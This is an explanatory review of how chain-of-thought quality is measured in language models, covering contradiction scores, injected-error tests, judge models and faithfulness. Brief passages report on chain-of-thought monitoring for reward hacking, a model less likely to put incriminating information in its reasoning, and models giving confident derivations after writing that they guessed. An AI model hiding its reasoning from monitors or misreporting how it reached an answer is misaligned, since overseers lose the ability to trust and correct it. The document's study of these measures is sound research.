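# Logical consistency and self-correction as measures of chain-of-thought quality in language models

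## What a chain of thought is and what can be measured in it

A chain of thought, or chain, is the text in which a language model works through a problem before giving its final answer. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. The model can therefore use intermediate results to produce later ones. A step is one unit of the chain, usually a sentence or a line of calculation.

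The term "chain of thought" goes back to *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google (2022). Their prompt placed a new question after eight solved problems with the reasoning written out, and the model then wrote out its own reasoning. With this prompt, Google's PaLM model set a new record on GSM8K, a collection of maths word problems. In control experiments, models that wrote a row of dots in place of the reasoning, or wrote the reasoning only after the answer, did about as well as they did with no reasoning. So the gain seems to come from the content of the steps and from their place before the answer. Models well below 100 billion parameters did not benefit, and Wei and colleagues found that these models wrote fluent but illogical chains.

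Reasoning models write long chains without any such examples in the prompt. Developers usually train them by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and shifts towards whatever earned a reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes this process in unusual detail. The company took a base model and sampled 16 attempts at each problem in maths, coding and logic. An attempt earned reward for a correct final answer and for keeping the reasoning and the answer inside the right tags, and training then favoured the attempts that beat their group's average. The reward did not depend on whether the steps were right. Accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition, the AIME, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Chains grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens, the model began to check its own work, and its use of the word "wait" jumped suddenly.

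This first model, R1-Zero, wrote chains that mixed English with Chinese and were hard to read. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek added example chains in a conversational style and a reward for staying in one language, which slightly lowered performance. R1's chains are therefore readable partly because it was trained to write that way, and they contain "wait" because training reinforced a habit that led to right answers. A reader can't infer from either feature whether the text records how the model reached its answer.

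### Why people read chains

Wei and colleagues described the chain as an "interpretable window" that lets a person see where the reasoning went wrong, though they acknowledged that fully explaining the model's computation remained an open question. People still usually read chains to check an answer or find a mistake, but developers now also use them to oversee the model itself. They run a monitor, usually a second language model, over the chains to look for signs of cheating or deceit. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI already does this to catch reward hacking, in which a model exploits the grading of a task instead of doing the work.

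Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, call monitorability a core pillar of OpenAI's safety cases, the arguments the company uses to justify its confidence that a system is safe. They also expect models' chains of thought to become harder to monitor as the models grow more intelligent. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports a change in that direction. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. Researchers therefore need to measure again, for each model, how useful its chain is as evidence.

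The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, asks in its *Issue Brief* (2026) for standard tests of the "clarity, coherence, and faithfulness" of chains. Coherence is fairly easy to test and faithfulness is very hard, so researchers may be tempted to use coherence as a proxy for faithfulness. Two kinds of measurement carry this risk. One searches a chain for contradictions. The other plants an error in the chain and checks for self-correction, which means the model repairs an error in its own reasoning without outside feedback.

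### Five properties in one shopping bill

Four pens at 3 dollars each and a notebook at 5 dollars cost 17 dollars. A model that works through this problem in writing can do well or badly in five respects, which are easy to confuse.

The answer is correct if it is 17. The steps are valid if each follows from the question and the earlier steps. The chain is coherent if it does not contradict itself or its answer. A chain or a step is load-bearing if changing its content changes the answer. A chain is faithful to the degree that it reflects the process that produced the answer.

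A reader who knows some arithmetic can judge a chain's correctness, validity and coherence by reading it. Finding out whether the chain is load-bearing, meaning that the model's answer depends on it, requires an experiment. This is typically an injected-error test, in which an experimenter plants an error in the chain, such as "4 × 3 = 14", and records what the model does next. If the model builds on the error and answers wrongly, the outcome is error propagation. If it writes that something is wrong, repairs it and answers correctly, the outcome is a stated correction. If it answers correctly without mentioning the error, the outcome is a silent recovery.

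| Case | The chain | Answer | Mistakes in the steps | Contradictions between steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound chain | Four pens cost 4 × 3 = 12. The notebook costs 5. 12 + 5 = 17. | 17 | None | None |
| Self-contradicting chain | Four pens cost 4 × 3 = 12. The notebook costs 5. The pens cost 15, so the total is 15 + 5 = 20. | 20 | The pens at 15 | 12 against 15 |
| Coherent misreading | The pens cost 3. The notebook costs 5. 3 + 5 = 8. | 8 | The price of one pen taken for all four | None |
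| Planted error, error propagation | Four pens cost 4 × 3 = 14. The notebook costs 5. 14 + 5 = 19. | 19 | 4 × 3 = 14 | None |
| Planted error, stated correction | Four pens cost 4 × 3 = 14. Wait, that is wrong: 4 × 3 = 12. The notebook costs 5. 12 + 5 = 17. | 17 | 4 × 3 = 14, withdrawn | 14 against 12, resolved |
| Planted error, silent recovery | Four pens cost 4 × 3 = 14. The notebook costs 5. 12 + 5 = 17. | 17 | 4 × 3 = 14, left standing | 14 against 12 |

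A coherent chain can be wrong. In the misreading example, every sum is right and no step contradicts another, so the error shows only when the chain is compared with the question. A chain that propagates a planted error is also coherent, because every later step follows from that error, and checking the steps for contradictions would miss it.

A correct answer can also follow a broken chain. In the silent recovery, the 12 cannot have come from the line that gives the cost of the pens, so the model must have got it some other way, perhaps by going back to the prices in the question. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same pattern in geometry. A model puts the hypotenuse of a triangle at 16 when it should be 13, then later adds 13 to the other two sides without mentioning the change, although following the written steps exactly would give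 a different perimeter.

The two families of measurement can give conflicting results for such a chain. Silent recovery passes a test of the final answer but scores lower in a search for contradictions. The stated correction may also score lower in that search, because it too contains both 14 and 12, unless the method separates withdrawn claims from those that still stand.

How often a right answer follows from faulty steps, or a wrong answer from mostly sound ones, depends on the model and the task. Wei and colleagues read 100 chains that Google's LaMDA model wrote for GSM8K problems. Of the 50 that ended in the right answer, two reached it by luck after faulty reasoning. Of the 50 that ended in a wrong answer, 46% were almost correct, with a slip such as a miscalculation or a missing step, and the other 54% had serious errors of understanding or coherence. The sample is small and the model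 is old, but the results suggest that a right answer is better evidence of sound reasoning than a wrong answer is of seriously flawed reasoning.

A model that corrects an error planted by the experimenter may or may not correct the same error when it made the error itself. The injected-error test measures only whether it corrects planted errors.

### When the chain does no work

The pens problem is so easy that a current model may well be able to answer 17 without writing any steps. Its chain would then be correct, valid and coherent but make no difference to the answer. This is usually called post-hoc reasoning, meaning text produced after the conclusion is settled.

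In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's answers depend on its chains of thought by cutting the chains short. They treated each sentence as a step, removed the later steps and asked the model to answer from what was left. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, having the chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On easy school science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time. The same model's answers therefore often depended on the chain for one kind of question and rarely for the other, and a single figure covering both would have hidden this difference.

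This difference matters in practice for overseers. The Frontier Model Forum expects monitoring to work best against harms that take complex reasoning, because the model probably needs its chain of thought for those. It expects monitoring to miss harms that take little reasoning.

In the pens example, the error propagated: changing 12 to 14 moved the answer from 17 to 19, which shows that the answer depended on the planted step. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. After a silent recovery, it suggests that the planted line had no effect on the answer. After a stated correction, the line clearly did affect the chain of thought, because the model corrected it there.

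### Faithfulness and plausibility

The standard definition of faithfulness is older than chains of thought. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, which covers explanations of language-processing systems in general, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". They contrast this with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. In their example, a judge receives a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge relies on reasons that played no part in the prediction, which they think may be the worst case.

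Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings of an explanation cannot test its faithfulness. People who could tell whether the explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Human ratings measure plausibility instead. Jacovi and Goldberg also object to using correct answers in tests of faithfulness, because a faithful explanation should account for a wrong prediction as well as a right one, and an answer key brings in people's ideas of what the model should have done. The same objection applies to self-correction scores, which count a return to the correct answer as a success.

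An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its output is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with the highlighting, but they would learn nothing from it about how the system decides. Jacovi and Goldberg add that faithfulness should be a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies and a determined critic can always find a case where it departs from the model's reasoning. It is more useful to ask how faithful explanations are for a given model, task or kind of input.

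Barez and colleagues define faithfulness more strictly, requiring the chain's reasoning to be sound as well. Suppose a model really does multiply 4 by 3 to get 14, writes this down and answers 19. Its chain is wrong but counts as faithful under Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, though not under the stricter one. The older definition is more useful here because it keeps validity separate from faithfulness, so one can test whether a score for either is informative about the other. It also covers the case that should worry readers most, in which a model recalls 17 from memory and then writes out the sound chain, which is unfaithful even though it contains no visible error.

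A chain of thought that affects the answer is closer to being faithful than one that is only coherent, but it can still be unfaithful. Barez and colleagues describe a triangle problem whose prompt contains a false hint, "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". A model may copy 32 into its last step without mentioning the hint. That step may well determine the answer, but the chain doesn't show where the number came from. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) argues that tests which compare only a model's outputs measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness.

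Some developers now ask for monitorability instead of faithfulness, meaning that a monitor can predict the property of interest from the chain. Guan and colleagues point out that a model doing long multiplication may skip the line "2 × 2 = 4", which makes its chain not fully faithful, but a monitor that knows the multiplication table can still follow it. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found in two case studies of three reasoning models that monitorability needs its own evidence. On security vulnerabilities, internal measurements showed that the models represented the relevant information and that it influenced their behaviour, yet a monitor given the reference answer did no better than always guessing the most common label. On factual questions with a hint from an authority, the monitor could tell changed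 answers from unchanged ones, but seven analyses of the models' internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change.

### Detectors and how to score them

Automatic measurement relies on three kinds of detector. An entailment classifier labels a pair of sentences as entailment, neutral or contradiction, a task known as natural language inference (NLI). It should label "the pens cost 12 dollars" and "the pens cost 15 dollars" as a contradiction. A judge model is a language model prompted to grade another model's text. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property, such as an error, from a model's internal activations, which are the numbers the model computes while processing text.

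Studies often report a detector's quality as an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the detector scores a random positive case (for instance, a self-contradicting chain) above a random negative one (a coherent chain). An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Cohen's kappa measures how far two graders agree beyond chance. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. If two graders each pass 90% of chains, they would be expected to agree on 82% of them by chance, so an observed agreement of 91% gives a kappa of only 0.5.

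## Finding contradictions between steps with an entailment classifier

An entailment classifier compares two short texts at a time, so to score a whole chain, a program splits it into steps, decides which steps to pair, runs the classifier on each pair and combines the results into one number. This needs neither an answer key nor access to the model that wrote the chain. The score depends heavily on the details of the method, and two published scores of this kind can give the same chain 0.1 and 1.0, on a scale where 1 is best.

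### Two rules for combining the pairs

Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, proposed 18 automatic scores for step-by-step reasoning. The one that searches for contradictions pairs every step with every earlier step, treats the final answer as the last step, and keeps only the worst pair:

all-pairs score = 1 − max p(sᵢ, sⱼ), over all pairs of steps with j < i

Here sᵢ is the i-th step of the chain, sⱼ is an earlier step, and p(sᵢ, sⱼ) is the classifier's probability that they contradict each other. Because max takes the largest of these probabilities, the score drops towards 0 if the classifier is confident of even one contradiction. A companion score compares the steps with the sentences of the question in the same way, so it may catch a misreading of the question.

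The names of these scores can mislead. Golovneva and colleagues call the all-pairs score "self-consistency", a term that more often means having a model solve a problem several times and taking the most common answer. Their "faithfulness" scores measure how closely the steps resemble the wording of the question and do not test how the model reached its answer.

Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026), in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, compare only neighbouring steps. Their framework, RQEval, rates models on six qualities, one of which is "local logical coherence":

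adjacent-pairs score = 1 − (1/N) × Σᵢ [cᵢ / (nᵢ − 1)]

N is the number of test items, and Σᵢ sums over them. The chain for item i has nᵢ steps and therefore nᵢ − 1 adjacent pairs, and cᵢ is the number of those pairs for which "contradiction" is the classifier's top label. The score for a single chain is one minus the share of its adjacent pairs with that label.

A longer version of the pens problem shows how far the two rules can diverge:

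1. The four pens cost 12 dollars altogether.
2. The notebook costs 5 dollars.
3. The total is the price of the pens plus the price of the notebook.
4. The four pens cost 15 dollars altogether.
5. The total is 20 dollars.

Suppose the classifier puts the probability of a contradiction at 0.9 between steps 1 and 4, and near zero for every other pair. The all-pairs rule checks all ten pairs, including this one, and gives a score of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The adjacent-pairs rule checks only 1 with 2, 2 with 3, 3 with 4, and 4 with 5. None of these conflict, so the chain scores 1 − 0/4 = 1.0. If step 4 came straight after step 1, the adjacent-pairs score would fall to 0.75 and the all-pairs score would stay at 0.1.

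A compromise is to compare each step with the few before it and average the worst result for each step. With a window of three steps, the example would score about 0.78.

No rule that checks steps in pairs can detect every contradiction. Without step 4, the chain states that the pens cost 12 dollars, the notebook costs 5 and the two together cost 20. No two of these statements conflict, but they cannot all be true. Both rules would give this chain a perfect score if the classifier labeled every pair correctly.

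### False alarms and diluted errors

The all-pairs rule scores a chain by its worst pair, so a single classifier mistake can give a sound chain a bad score. The risk grows quickly with length because a chain of n steps has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If the classifier wrongly and independently flagged 1% of harmless pairs, a five-step chain would have about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. A 20-step chain, with 190 pairs, would have about an 85% chance. At 100 steps, which is not unusual for a reasoning model, there are 4,950 pairs and a false alarm would be practically certain.

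Comparing every pair of steps in isolation would flag some good reasoning as contradictory, even with a perfect classifier. For example, a solution may state that Ann has five apples, that she gives two away, and that she has three. The first and last statements conflict when compared without the second. An argument by cases has the same problem, because it may suppose that a number is even and later suppose that it is odd.

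Comparing only neighbours avoids many of these false alarms and requires far fewer comparisons, 99 for a chain of 100 steps. But it misses most long-range contradictions, which are arguably the ones a human reader most needs help with. Averaging also distorts the score, because one contradictory pair reduces a two-sentence answer's score to 0 but lowers the score of a 101-step chain by only 0.01. A model could therefore raise its score by padding its chains with harmless sentences.

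### How well the all-pairs score finds errors

Golovneva and colleagues tested their scores on two kinds of chain. They took correct reference chains and introduced errors into some of them, such as a missing step or a wrong calculation. They also asked five expert annotators to mark the errors in model-written chains.

They report the results as Somers' D, a rank correlation. For a yes-or-no label, such as whether a chain contains a planted error, it equals twice the AUROC minus one. The two scores that use the entailment classifier reached 0.917 (an AUROC of about 0.96) on EntailmentBank, a collection of deductive arguments. They reached only 0.331 (about 0.67) on the MATH dataset of competition problems, and 0.345 (also about 0.67) against the experts' labels for GSM8K.

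These figures somewhat overstate the method's performance, because each is the best result across several types of error and covers both the comparison between steps and the comparison with the question. The contradiction score alone may do worse. Still, the gap between deductive arguments and mathematics is large. Golovneva and colleagues suspect that changes such as shuffled numbers or a swapped operation are hard for metrics based on language models and entailment classifiers to detect.

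They also found that a threshold chosen on one dataset can fail on another. Within a dataset, their scores usually separated altered chains from intact ones. But when they applied a cut-off for repeated steps from EntailmentBank to a set of commonsense explanations, it marked nearly all the chains as faulty, including the intact ones. They saw similar drift across their metrics. A contradiction score of 0.7 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what sound chains score on the same kind of task.

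### Coherence and accuracy in seven models

Şenol and colleagues applied RQEval to seven models on 975 items. The items were 250 problems from GSM8K; 225 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects; 250 yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, which take several unstated steps to answer; and 250 synthetic problems. They capped responses at 256 tokens for most of the models, so the chains were much shorter than those of current reasoning models. Gemini 2.5 Flash reasons internally before it replies, and its score covers only the visible response.

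| Model | Accuracy, all items | Coherence, all items | Accuracy, GSM8K | Coherence, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.783 | 0.836 | 0.880 | 0.865 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.719 | 0.759 | 0.904 | 0.680 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.674 | 0.782 | 0.812 | 0.672 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.636 | 0.838 | 0.844 | 0.721 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.600 | 0.811 | 0.552 | 0.670 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.468 | 0.826 | 0.344 | 0.713 |
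| Phi-2 | 0.426 | 0.860 | 0.240 | 0.762 |

Phi-2, a small Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, had the highest coherence and the lowest accuracy. Across the 28 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between coherence and accuracy was −0.083, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.435 to 0.291. This interval rules out a strong correlation but not a moderate one in either direction. Şenol and colleagues acknowledge that the 28 results are not independent, because the same models and datasets recur.

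Şenol and colleagues conclude that the coherence score carries information that accuracy does not. They may be right, but a score that was mostly noise would also fail to correlate with accuracy. The coherence score had no significant correlation with any of the other five qualities in RQEval either.

The GSM8K results give some reason to suspect that the classifier's labels are noisy. DeepSeek-V3 solved 90% of those problems with a coherence of 0.680, so the classifier labelled nearly a third of the adjacent pairs in an average response as contradictory. A model that accurate is unlikely to contradict itself so often. The classifier probably mislabels ordinary calculation steps, in which one number replaces another, as contradictions. Şenol and colleagues did not check its labels against human judgements.

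This matters if people use the score to choose a model. For legal and compliance work, RQEval suggests weighting coherence at 35% of the total and accuracy at 15%. The seven models ranked in the same order as under equal weights, but the coherence score could decide the order if models were closer in accuracy.

### Short answers and full stops

A one-sentence answer has no adjacent pairs, so the adjacent-pairs formula would divide by zero. RQEval gives such an answer a perfect 1.0 because a single step cannot contradict itself, but this rewards a model for leaving out its reasoning. A model that answers half of the questions in one sentence and scores 0.7 on the rest would average 0.85, which is higher than a model that always includes its reasoning and scores 0.8.

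Şenol and colleagues note that a one-sentence response may avoid reasoning, and suggest that a later version could adjust for depth. Without a breakdown by response length, it is unclear how much of Phi-2's lead comes from this rule. Phi-2's highest score, 0.974, was on StrategyQA, where its accuracy of 0.524 was close to chance.

How a program splits a response into steps can also change the result. Şenol and colleagues say they split responses at "period boundaries". One of their synthetic problems is to find how far a train travels in 2.5 hours at 60 km/h, and a correct solution might contain the line "60 × 2.5 = 150 km". A program that cuts at every full stop would turn this into "60 × 2" and "5 = 150 km", and the classifier would then compare two meaningless fragments. A one-line answer containing a decimal would also lose its automatic perfect score.

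Requiring a space after the full stop would keep 2.5 in one piece, but would still turn each number in a numbered list into a separate step. A calculation set out on separate lines without full stops could also run together into one long step, unless the program treats line breaks as boundaries. Mathematical text is full of decimals, lists and bare equations, so researchers who use these scores on it should inspect the split steps before trusting the results.

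### Agreement with human readers

There is little direct evidence on how well people agree with such scores. In *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024), eight annotators judged, among other things, whether each step was consistent with the steps before it. Scores from an automatic check of logical consistency had a small but statistically significant correlation with their judgements.

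*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judge models, used an entailment classifier for a task similar to checking a chain of thought against its answer. A judge model gives a verdict and a written rationale, and the classifier predicts which verdict the rationale supports. Annotators read 390 rationales in English, Norwegian and Urdu and agreed with the classifier on 72% of them (Cohen's kappa 0.58). When the judge model's verdict was wrong, the classifier underestimated how well the rationale matched that verdict.

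On human-written rationales, the classifier recovered the writers' verdicts with 81% to 88% accuracy in six languages, but only 56% in Yoruba. A low coherence score in a language the classifier handles badly may reflect the classifier's errors more than flaws in the chain.

Şenol and colleagues cite an upper limit of 0.453 on the rank correlation between entailment-based scores and human judgements. The raters scored chains for clarity, coherence, cohesion and informativeness on five-point scales but did not mark contradictions, so the figure is a poor guide to how well a classifier finds them. A better test would be to have people label pairs of steps from the chains under study and compare their labels with the classifier's.

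### Why a correction can lower the score

When a model writes "14. No, 12.", it corrects itself, as a reader would want, but a contradiction score counts only the conflict between the two answers. The three outcomes of the injected-error test on the pens problem illustrate this. In all three chains, the experimenter has planted "4 × 3 = 14" in the first step. The scores below assume that the classifier gives a contradiction probability of 0.9 to any pair of steps that disagree about the cost of the pens, and zero to every other pair.

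| Outcome | Rest of the chain | Answer | All-pairs score | Adjacent-pairs score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error propagation | The notebook costs 5. 14 + 5 = 19. | 19 (wrong) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Stated correction | Wait, that is wrong: 4 × 3 = 12. The notebook costs 5. 12 + 5 = 17. | 17 (right) | 0.1 | 0.67 |
| Silent recovery | The notebook costs 5. 12 + 5 = 17. | 17 (right) | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Both rules give their top score to the only chain with a wrong answer. The all-pairs rule cannot distinguish the model that corrected the error from the one that left it in place. The adjacent-pairs rule scores the silent recovery higher than the stated correction, because the notebook happens to come between the two conflicting figures. Using either score as a training reward would teach the model to build on its mistakes, or at least to leave them unacknowledged.

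This is a practical problem for reasoning models because training can lead them to check their work, as it did with R1-Zero. A classifier will find more contradictions when such a model revises its work more openly.

A resolved correction would be coherent even if corrections reliably predicted wrong answers. A score that falls with every correction might still have some value for predicting those answers. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* evaluated ten reasoning models on mathematics and science and found that chains with more review tended to be less accurate. But a model can review a step without withdrawing it, and hard problems probably cause both more review and more errors.

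The obvious remedy is to leave withdrawn steps out of the comparison. Neither the all-pairs rule nor the adjacent-pairs rule does this, and Şenol and colleagues list self-correction as a possible addition to RQEval. *D-SMART* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest method, which is part of a system for keeping chatbots consistent over long conversations. The system stores the facts from a conversation in a memory. After each turn, a language model compares the new facts with the stored ones, deletes any stored facts that the new ones contradict or replace, and adds the new ones. If a user first gave the price of the pens as 14 dollars and then as 12, only 12 would remain.

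The consistency score that Lei and colleagues use compares each turn with the dialogue history. It equals (P_E − P_C + 1)/2, where P_E is the classifier's probability of entailment and P_C its probability of contradiction. A correction that conflicts with the history can therefore lower the score. A statement that the classifier confidently labels neutral gets only 0.5, which would be harsh for a chain of thought, because many useful steps add something that the earlier ones do not entail.

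One could not use the memory unchanged to score chains, because it deletes an old fact whenever a new one conflicts with it, even if no one has admitted a mistake. In the silent recovery, the 12 would replace the 14, which would remove the contradiction. A score for chains would need a narrower exemption that drops a step only if the model has explicitly withdrawn it. The stated correction would then score 1.0 under both rules, and the silent recovery would keep its 0.1 under the all-pairs rule. A model that wrote "No, 12" and then added 14 to 5 anyway would still lose points, but the propagated error would keep its perfect score.

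Applying such an exemption would require more context than the two sentences being compared. In "Wait, that is wrong", the word "that" may refer to the previous line, a figure from ten lines earlier or a whole approach, and any later steps that relied on the withdrawn claim should be treated as withdrawn too. An entailment classifier working on isolated pairs cannot determine which steps these are, whereas a judge model can at least read the whole chain.

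## Finding contradictions with a judge model or a logic checker

A judge model reads a whole chain and a written criterion, often along with the question, and gives a verdict. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) told their judges to check for logical inconsistency by looking for two or more parts of a response that are "mutually incompatible", or a conclusion that conflicts with the response's own premises or calculations.

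A judge model can process more than two steps at once, so it can detect three statements that are inconsistent together even when every pair is consistent. This also lets it track a change in Ann's apples from five to three without wrongly flagging a contradiction.

The wording of the criterion still matters. Liu and colleagues' version also covers a response that contradicts one of its earlier statements, which includes a response that states a correction. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (Santano, 2026) avoided one form of this problem by telling the judge not to penalise a model for considering several directions before settling on one.

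### Comparing the chain with the answer

Santano used a judge model to search the records of AI safety tests for answers that do not fit the reasoning before them. The test questions have no single right answer, so the judge does not check whether answers are correct. It would pass a chain of thought in which a planted error leads to 19, as long as the final answer is also 19.

The judge checks for six faults in a fixed order and assigns the first that applies. The table lists them in that order, with invented chains for the pens problem. For each label, precision is the share of its uses that were correct, and recall is the share of true cases the judge found.

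| Fault | Example chain | Example answer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent reasoning | The question is about pens and a notebook. | 17 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Contradictory reasoning | The pens cost 12, so the total is 17. The pens cost 15, so the total is 20. | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Apparent confusion | Four, then the notebook, so the price of three is what the pens were. | 17 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
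| Reasoning reversal | 12 + 5 = 17, so the total is 17. | 20 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Reasoning abandonment | The total is 17, but the shop may add tax, which I should mention. | 17, with no mention of tax | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Perfunctory reasoning | I need to add up some prices. | 17, with 12 for the pens and 5 for the notebook | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The precision and recall figures come from 60 labelled transcripts, which Santano built partly by editing real ones to introduce a fault. Each fault has only four to seven examples, so one different verdict would change a figure noticeably. Santano also chose the judge, Claude Opus 4.6, for its results on these transcripts after many rounds of revision, so the figures probably overstate its performance. With the same prompt, overall recall was 0.71 for Opus 4.6, 0.63 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.39 for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

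Opus 4.6 identified none of the five transcripts that contained contradictory reasoning. It probably didn't label most of them consistent, because 94% of the transcripts it gave that label were consistent. It seems to have noticed a problem without recognising it as a contradiction.

Santano then ran the judge on unedited records from Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. The judge flagged between 0% and 26% of the records, depending on the model and the test. On open-ended moral questions, the rate was about 1% for Gemini and DeepSeek and 10% for gpt-oss-120b. The rate was usually higher on multiple-choice questions about the model's own situation, reaching 26% for Gemini and 17% for DeepSeek on different question sets.

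Most of the flagged records had cursory or missing reasoning. Fewer were flagged for reversal, abandonment or contradiction, but the judge missed all five contradictions in the trial, so its low count of contradictions is weak evidence that they were rare.

Some of these results may reflect what the developers disclose. Perfunctory reasoning was the main fault behind the 26%, but Google's interface returned only a summary of Gemini's reasoning, which does not prove that the full reasoning was perfunctory. In one DeepSeek record that the judge labelled as absent reasoning, the reasoning field was empty.

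Reversals are easier to interpret. In one record, Gemini had to guess which stage of its development a piece of build code came from. Its summary ended by favouring "evaluation", but Gemini answered "pretraining".

*Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied the same mismatch in eight reasoning models and called it self-disagreement. In one example, the reasoning arrives at 70 but the final answer is 777. The rate of self-disagreement exceeded 30% for DeepSeek-R1-1.5B and Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest models in their families. This rate covers only cases in which a model had already changed its answer in response to a different setting or a misleading cue, so it could be much lower in ordinary use.

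They also found that all eight models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were guessing, then gave the user the same answer with a confident derivation. Comparing only the answers would miss this mismatch.

*Beg to Differ* (2025) records separately whether the answer is correct and whether the reasoning supports it. An answer that follows from an earlier error in the reasoning is wrong but supported. If the reasoning ends at 19 but the model gives the correct answer, 17, the reasoning doesn't support that answer.

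### How reliable the judges are

Liu and colleagues tested OpenAI's gpt-6-sol as a judge on 755 chains that people had labelled for an earlier study by Golovneva and colleagues. Of these, 89 contained a contradiction. The judge missed 63% of those 89 and wrongly flagged 7% of the other chains. Because contradictions were rare, even that low rate produced about 47 wrong flags, compared with 33 correct ones.

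Performance varied widely with the kind of reasoning. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on chains with and without contradictions, so guessing would give 50%. It was 84% for GSM8K maths problems, 53% for questions about everyday situations, and 48% for explanations of how two sentences relate.

For a yes-or-no verdict, balanced accuracy equals the AUROC. The judge's 0.84 on GSM8K therefore compares favorably with the best entailment-based score's AUROC of about 0.67 on the same dataset, although the two figures were computed with different error labels.

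Two features of the test may have lowered gpt-6-sol's results. The human label for contradiction also included incoherent reasoning, so it was broader than the criterion the judge received. Liu and colleagues also asked for a verdict without an explanation, so the judge could not write out its checks. Still, a Perplexity model that returns only a label and a probability did slightly better on these chains, at less than 1% of the cost.

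Natural contradictions are rare and people can disagree about them, so researchers also test judges on errors they have inserted. Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C²-Faith*, started from 450 solutions to competition maths problems in which human annotators had marked every step correct. In each solution, a language model rewrote one step from the middle of the chain so that it sounded plausible but no longer followed, and the other steps stayed the same. The model might change "add 19x" to "subtract 19x".

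In the single-step task, the judge received the earlier steps and had to decide whether the next one followed. In the whole-chain task, it had to find the first step that did not follow, if any. Mittal and Arike also ran both tasks on the original chains to measure false alarms.

| Judge | Single step: fault detected | Single step: false alarms | Whole chain: fault detected | Whole chain: false alarms | Whole chain: exact step found |
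|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 54.9% | 57.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 49.3% | 55.8% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 40.4% | 68.0% |

The judges' high detection rates came with many false alarms. DeepSeek-V3.1 detected the most faults in the single-step task, but it also rejected nearly 30% of the sound steps. When given whole chains, the judges found fault with 40% to 55% of the solutions that people had marked correct throughout.

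Checking one step at a time would not avoid this. If o4-mini's single-step false alarms were independent, it would wrongly flag at least one step in about three-quarters of sound chains with 13 steps, the typical length. Some of these false alarms may occur because the single-step prompt left out the question, so a step that takes a number from the question could look unsupported.

When the judges detected a fault in a whole chain, they placed it within two steps of the right position 76% to 81% of the time. Their guesses tended to be too early. A person could use a judge to find the part of a chain that needs rereading, but it can't be relied on to identify the exact step.

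Errors in symbols were easier to detect than errors in prose. In the single-step task, o4-mini detected 93% of swapped numbers and 95% of swapped operators, but only 81% of moderately reworded steps. This fits gpt-6-sol's better results on arithmetic.

The judges were also poor at noticing missing steps. Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the middle steps and asked the judges to rate how much of the necessary reasoning remained, from 0 to 4. The average scores were between 2.9 and 3.3. GPT-4.1 gave an average of 2.2 when it could see the original chain and the deleted steps.

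Tests with planted errors probably overstate how well judges perform. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, compared chains containing planted errors with chains containing a model's own errors. On GSM8K, GPT-4o classified 75% of the steps correctly in the first group and 54% in the second. The planted errors were easier even though the later steps had been adjusted to follow from them. Mittal and Arike left the later steps unchanged, which gives a judge reading the whole chain an extra clue.

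### Checking each step against its premises

Much of a long chain of thought is irrelevant to any one step, so Mukherjee and colleagues have a language model list each step's premises, the earlier steps needed to verify it. These links form a graph. The model then checks each step's arithmetic on its own and its logic against only those premises. Finally, a program follows the links and marks what Mukherjee and colleagues call accumulation errors, steps that are sound in themselves but rest on a faulty premise.

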